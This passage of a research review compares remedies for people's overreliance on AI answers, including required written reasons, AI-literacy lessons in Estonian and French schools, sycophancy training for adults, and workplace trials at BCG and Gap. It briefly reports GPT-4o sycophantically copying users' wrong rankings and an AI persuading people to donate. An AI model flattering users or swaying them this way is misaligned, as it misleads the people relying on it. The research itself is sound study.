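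Chen and Gero measured engagement but did not measure whether people detected errors. A person can remember a paragraph well and feel that it is their own even if it contains a false claim from the model.

### Benefits and costs

The table compares the remedies, including the clarifying questions, which increased overreliance. The evidence is weakest for willingness to keep using a tool, because none of these studies tracked whether people continued to use it.

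| Intervention | Bad suggestions accepted | Good suggestions kept | Effort | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | Fewer than with what-if questions, but no significant difference from the control group | No significant difference | No significant difference in overall workload | 5 of 12 interviewees wanted them in everyday tools |
| What-if questions | More than with assumption questions | No significant difference | No significant difference in overall workload | 3 of 12 interviewees wanted them in everyday tools |
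| Written reasons | Fewer (41% instead of 65%) | About the same (86% and 81%) | More than twice the decision time | No data |
| Clarifying questions | More faulty replies accepted unchanged (52% instead of 39%) | More correct replies accepted unchanged (76% instead of 61%) | Less time reading and evaluating | Higher satisfaction |
| Deep3 | No data | No data | No significant difference in workload | No significant difference in user experience |
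| Friction at each turn | No data | No data | More workload and time | Frustration and workarounds |
| Later access to the model | No data | No data | No data | No data |

Written reasons were the only remedy that significantly reduced the acceptance of bad suggestions compared with a group that had no remedy. Highlighting and implicit answers seemed to make people reject more good advice as well as bad, a problem that written reasons avoided.

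The main drawback of requiring reasons is the time it takes. Among students who did not accept everything, the group that gave reasons took about 22 seconds longer per suggestion, or three minutes over eight suggestions. The requirement reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points, or about one of the four each student saw, so preventing each flawed acceptance took roughly three minutes. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and students responded in the same way, it would take about 15 minutes. That may be worthwhile for a medical report but not for a routine email.

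People may also avoid a tool that requires them to give reasons. The students had to complete the activity for a class, but an office worker can usually switch to another chatbot.

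## Tests of teaching people to question AI answers

A habit of checking answers would stay with people when they switch chatbots, unlike an interface that demands effort from them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend teaching users how AI systems work and where they fail. They also suggest plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, since few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means for their own questions.

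Two school experiments tested such teaching, with results that at first look contradictory.

### A text for pupils in Estonia

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 pupils in their last year of school. A randomly assigned group of 19 spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT predicts words, how to write prompts and what mistakes to expect, with screenshots of real errors. The text also advised them to ask a question several times, ask for the reasoning and check facts elsewhere. The other 17 read only the introduction, which described ChatGPT's strengths.

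All the pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were wrong, including one in which an object weighed −200 grams. For each puzzle, pupils either used ChatGPT's answer or picked a different one from a list.

| Outcome | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% (difference not significant) |
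| Correct advice ignored | 19.1% | 36.8% (p = 0.025) |

Overall, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The full text did not significantly reduce this, even in a one-sided test, which makes a reduction easier to detect. The text also nearly doubled the share of correct suggestions that pupils ignored.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made pupils distrust ChatGPT in general, because general distrust should also have reduced overreliance. But the sample is too small to rule out general distrust. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overreliance runs from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the text could have reduced acceptance of wrong and correct advice by the same amount.

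Some pupils may also have declined the advice because they wanted to solve the puzzles themselves. The text ended with a reminder that ChatGPT does not replace thinking. When ChatGPT was right, a pupil who declined its answer and then worked out the same one could not choose it, because the researchers had removed it from the list. The researchers counted this as ignoring correct advice, although the pupil had not judged the advice wrong.

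Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance. In one, by Chiang and Yin (2021), the text warned that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. That may have helped people decide when to doubt the AI, whereas the Estonian pupils learned that ChatGPT's errors were unpredictable.

### A workshop in France

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent reply still needs checking. They discussed faulty replies as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt if necessary. The exercises did not use the science problems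 from the later test.

The researchers could not assign pupils individually at random, so the timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended but missed the test, and 19 others did not finish it. The analysis covered the remaining 116, aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended the workshop.

The test took place two days after the workshop. Pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt that they could accept or replace. They were not told that three of the six prompts left out important information.

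| Outcome | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Complete prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% (difference not significant) |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Pupils also judged whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Among those who had attended the workshop, these judgments depended more on whether the prompt was vague or complete. Because vague prompts usually produced poor replies, Clerc and colleagues take this difference as evidence of better judgment.

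There is weaker evidence that the workshop made pupils more selective about prompts. Workshop pupils accepted fewer vague prompts, but the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between vague and complete prompts. Their advantage may have come from what they did after accepting or rejecting a prompt. Pupils who had not taken the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they accepted one, while workshop pupils scored no lower. Follow-up questions were associated with better answers only in the workshop group. The researchers did not collect the conversations, so they could not check whether workshop pupils wrote better prompts and questions.

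The groups may also have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues did not measure science ability, so the 1.1-point difference could reflect stronger classes. Their statistical tests did not account for pupils in the same class sharing teachers and lessons, which can make results look more certain than they are.

### Possible reasons for the different results

The two experiments differed in almost every respect.

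| | Estonia | France |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 36, aged 18–19 | 116, aged 13–15 |
| Assignment | Individual, random | By class, from the timetable |
| Teaching | Four-minute text | Two-hour workshop with practice |
| Test | Same session | Two days later |
| Task | Mathematical puzzles with fixed advice | Science problems with a live chatbot |
| Main outcomes | Wrong and correct advice accepted | Prompts accepted, replies judged, follow-up questions asked |

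Practice may work better than facts alone, but the workshop included both and lasted about 30 times as long as the reading. Separating the effect of practice from that of time would require another group that spent two hours on facts without practice. The effect of age is just as hard to assess, because all the older pupils received the text and all the younger ones attended the workshop.

The type of task probably mattered. The Estonian pupils read advice to ask again and to ask for reasons, but they were then shown screenshots, so they could not ask anything. They could improve their decisions only by working through the mathematics. The French pupils had a live chatbot, so they could use what they had practised.

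The Estonian result may not have been significant because the sample was too small. Its confidence interval includes a 15-point fall in overreliance, as large as the fall in accepted vague prompts in France. A small sample does not as easily explain the increase in ignored correct advice, although the size of that increase is very uncertain.

The results may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Accepting a vague prompt differs from accepting a wrong answer, and Clerc and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers pupils accepted. The workshop might have improved how pupils used the chatbot without changing their overreliance on it.

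In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), researchers taught people which kinds of question a model fails on, an approach that had shown little benefit in earlier research. The teaching was effective when measured by how well people predicted the model's failures, on a task where it had not improved the joint accuracy of people and AI. This result does not by itself show less overreliance, because people may predict an error and still not act on the prediction.

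Questionnaires alone would have been misleading in both school experiments. Estonian pupils who read the full text said they had learned more about using ChatGPT, but their decisions were no better. The French pupils' behaviour changed after the workshop, but their answers about AI barely did. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, proposes testing knowledge, checking and reliance separately, because someone may know a lot about AI and still check little. It does not test whether this would lead to better training.

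### Trials with adults

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught 60 adults to use a live chatbot more critically. The participants had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. In two scenarios before the training and two after it, they ranked survival items on their own, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking.

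All 60 participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

Neither form of training measurably improved people's final rankings, and the training against sycophancy did not reduce how often GPT-4o repeated users' wrong choices. Compared with general advice, it cut by about three-quarters the odds that the model would place a wrong item in exactly the same position as the user had. But the groups differed on a related measure of agreement before the training, so part of the change may be regression to the mean. Koyuturk and colleagues write in their abstract that the training improved the AI's advice, but their results show that the model copied users' rankings less, not that its advice became more accurate.

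In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people play the part of a language model in training. Players predicted words, imitated sample answers and chose between replies, with feedback after each choice. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. The 274 American participants then interacted with an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels.

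Participants who had played the game had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by the AI than the control group. If the AI had persuaded half the control group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the players. The effect was only just significant (p = 0.045), and trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

Resisting persuasion differs from rejecting wrong answers. The charity was Save the Children, and refusing to donate was not an error. Among people who paid, players gave more to the charity and less to the AI that named no cause, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a sign of discernment. They report no significance test for these amounts, and the comparison excludes everyone who refused to pay.

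Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) found a more selective effect in a trial of health education, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* They analysed 592 responses from Australian adults without university degrees. Some participants watched a short animation about which health questions are riskier to ask ChatGPT, some saw the same messages as images, and the rest saw neither. All participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions.

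| Type of question | No teaching | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, such as whether symptoms need a doctor | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Lower risk, such as learning about a condition | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |

The teaching that Ayre and colleagues tested addresses one part of overreliance: delegating to AI when that is undesirable. It lowered people's intention to ask risky questions without putting them off safer ones. But participants had just learned which questions were risky, and the researchers did not observe what they later asked. Someone who asks a risky question anyway may also be no better at spotting a wrong reply.

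### Training at work

The largest workplace trial suggests that training can make people better at using AI without making them better at noticing its errors. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023, and some had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

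About half the consultants developed a new shoe, work that GPT-4 did well. The others had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet pointed to the wrong brand, and GPT-4 tended to miss the details in the interview notes that were needed to correct this.

| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task, quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
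| Brand task, correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task, average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training improved the shoe proposals by a small but statistically significant amount. On the brand task, trained consultants were right less often than untrained consultants with the same AI, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). They also finished almost five minutes sooner. Learning to get good output from GPT-4 may have made them less inclined to return to the interview notes. The course taught them to use GPT-4 effectively, so a course on checking its answers might have had a different effect.

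*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports another workplace experiment, with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group learned to treat Microsoft Copilot as a "thought partner" and to refine its output through conversation. The other received standard training in its features. The first group's best documents were better than the second group's best, but the first group worked in the afternoon and the second in the morning. Only 210 people produced a document that the researchers could grade. Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, did not measure whether participants accepted errors from Copilot.

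*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial in Pakistan, had no untrained group, so it cannot show that training fails. Some commentators still treat it as proof, including AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, which concluded from the results that "This isn't an education problem."

Another approach is to train people in general reasoning. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*, randomly assigned the classes of 1,053 first-year university students to training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both or neither. Trained students more often explained why their ideas for a university shop would work and what would prove those ideas wrong, including when they had ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised students' marks, but the training did not. Asirvatham and colleagues did not test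 whether students used this reasoning to question ChatGPT's answers.

### How long the lessons last

None of these trials retested people weeks later. The French pupils took the test two days after the training, and most other participants took it in the same session. People may forget what they learned, or stop checking once they have seen many good answers.

Lessons about particular weaknesses can also become outdated. The Estonian text warned that ChatGPT sometimes fails at simple logic, as GPT-4o did in 2024, but current models rarely fail on school puzzles of this kind. Suppose a model were right on 95 of 100 puzzles and pupils accepted its correct and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment. Pupils who had read only the introduction would correctly accept or reject its answer on 79 puzzles, compared with 63 for those who had read the full text.
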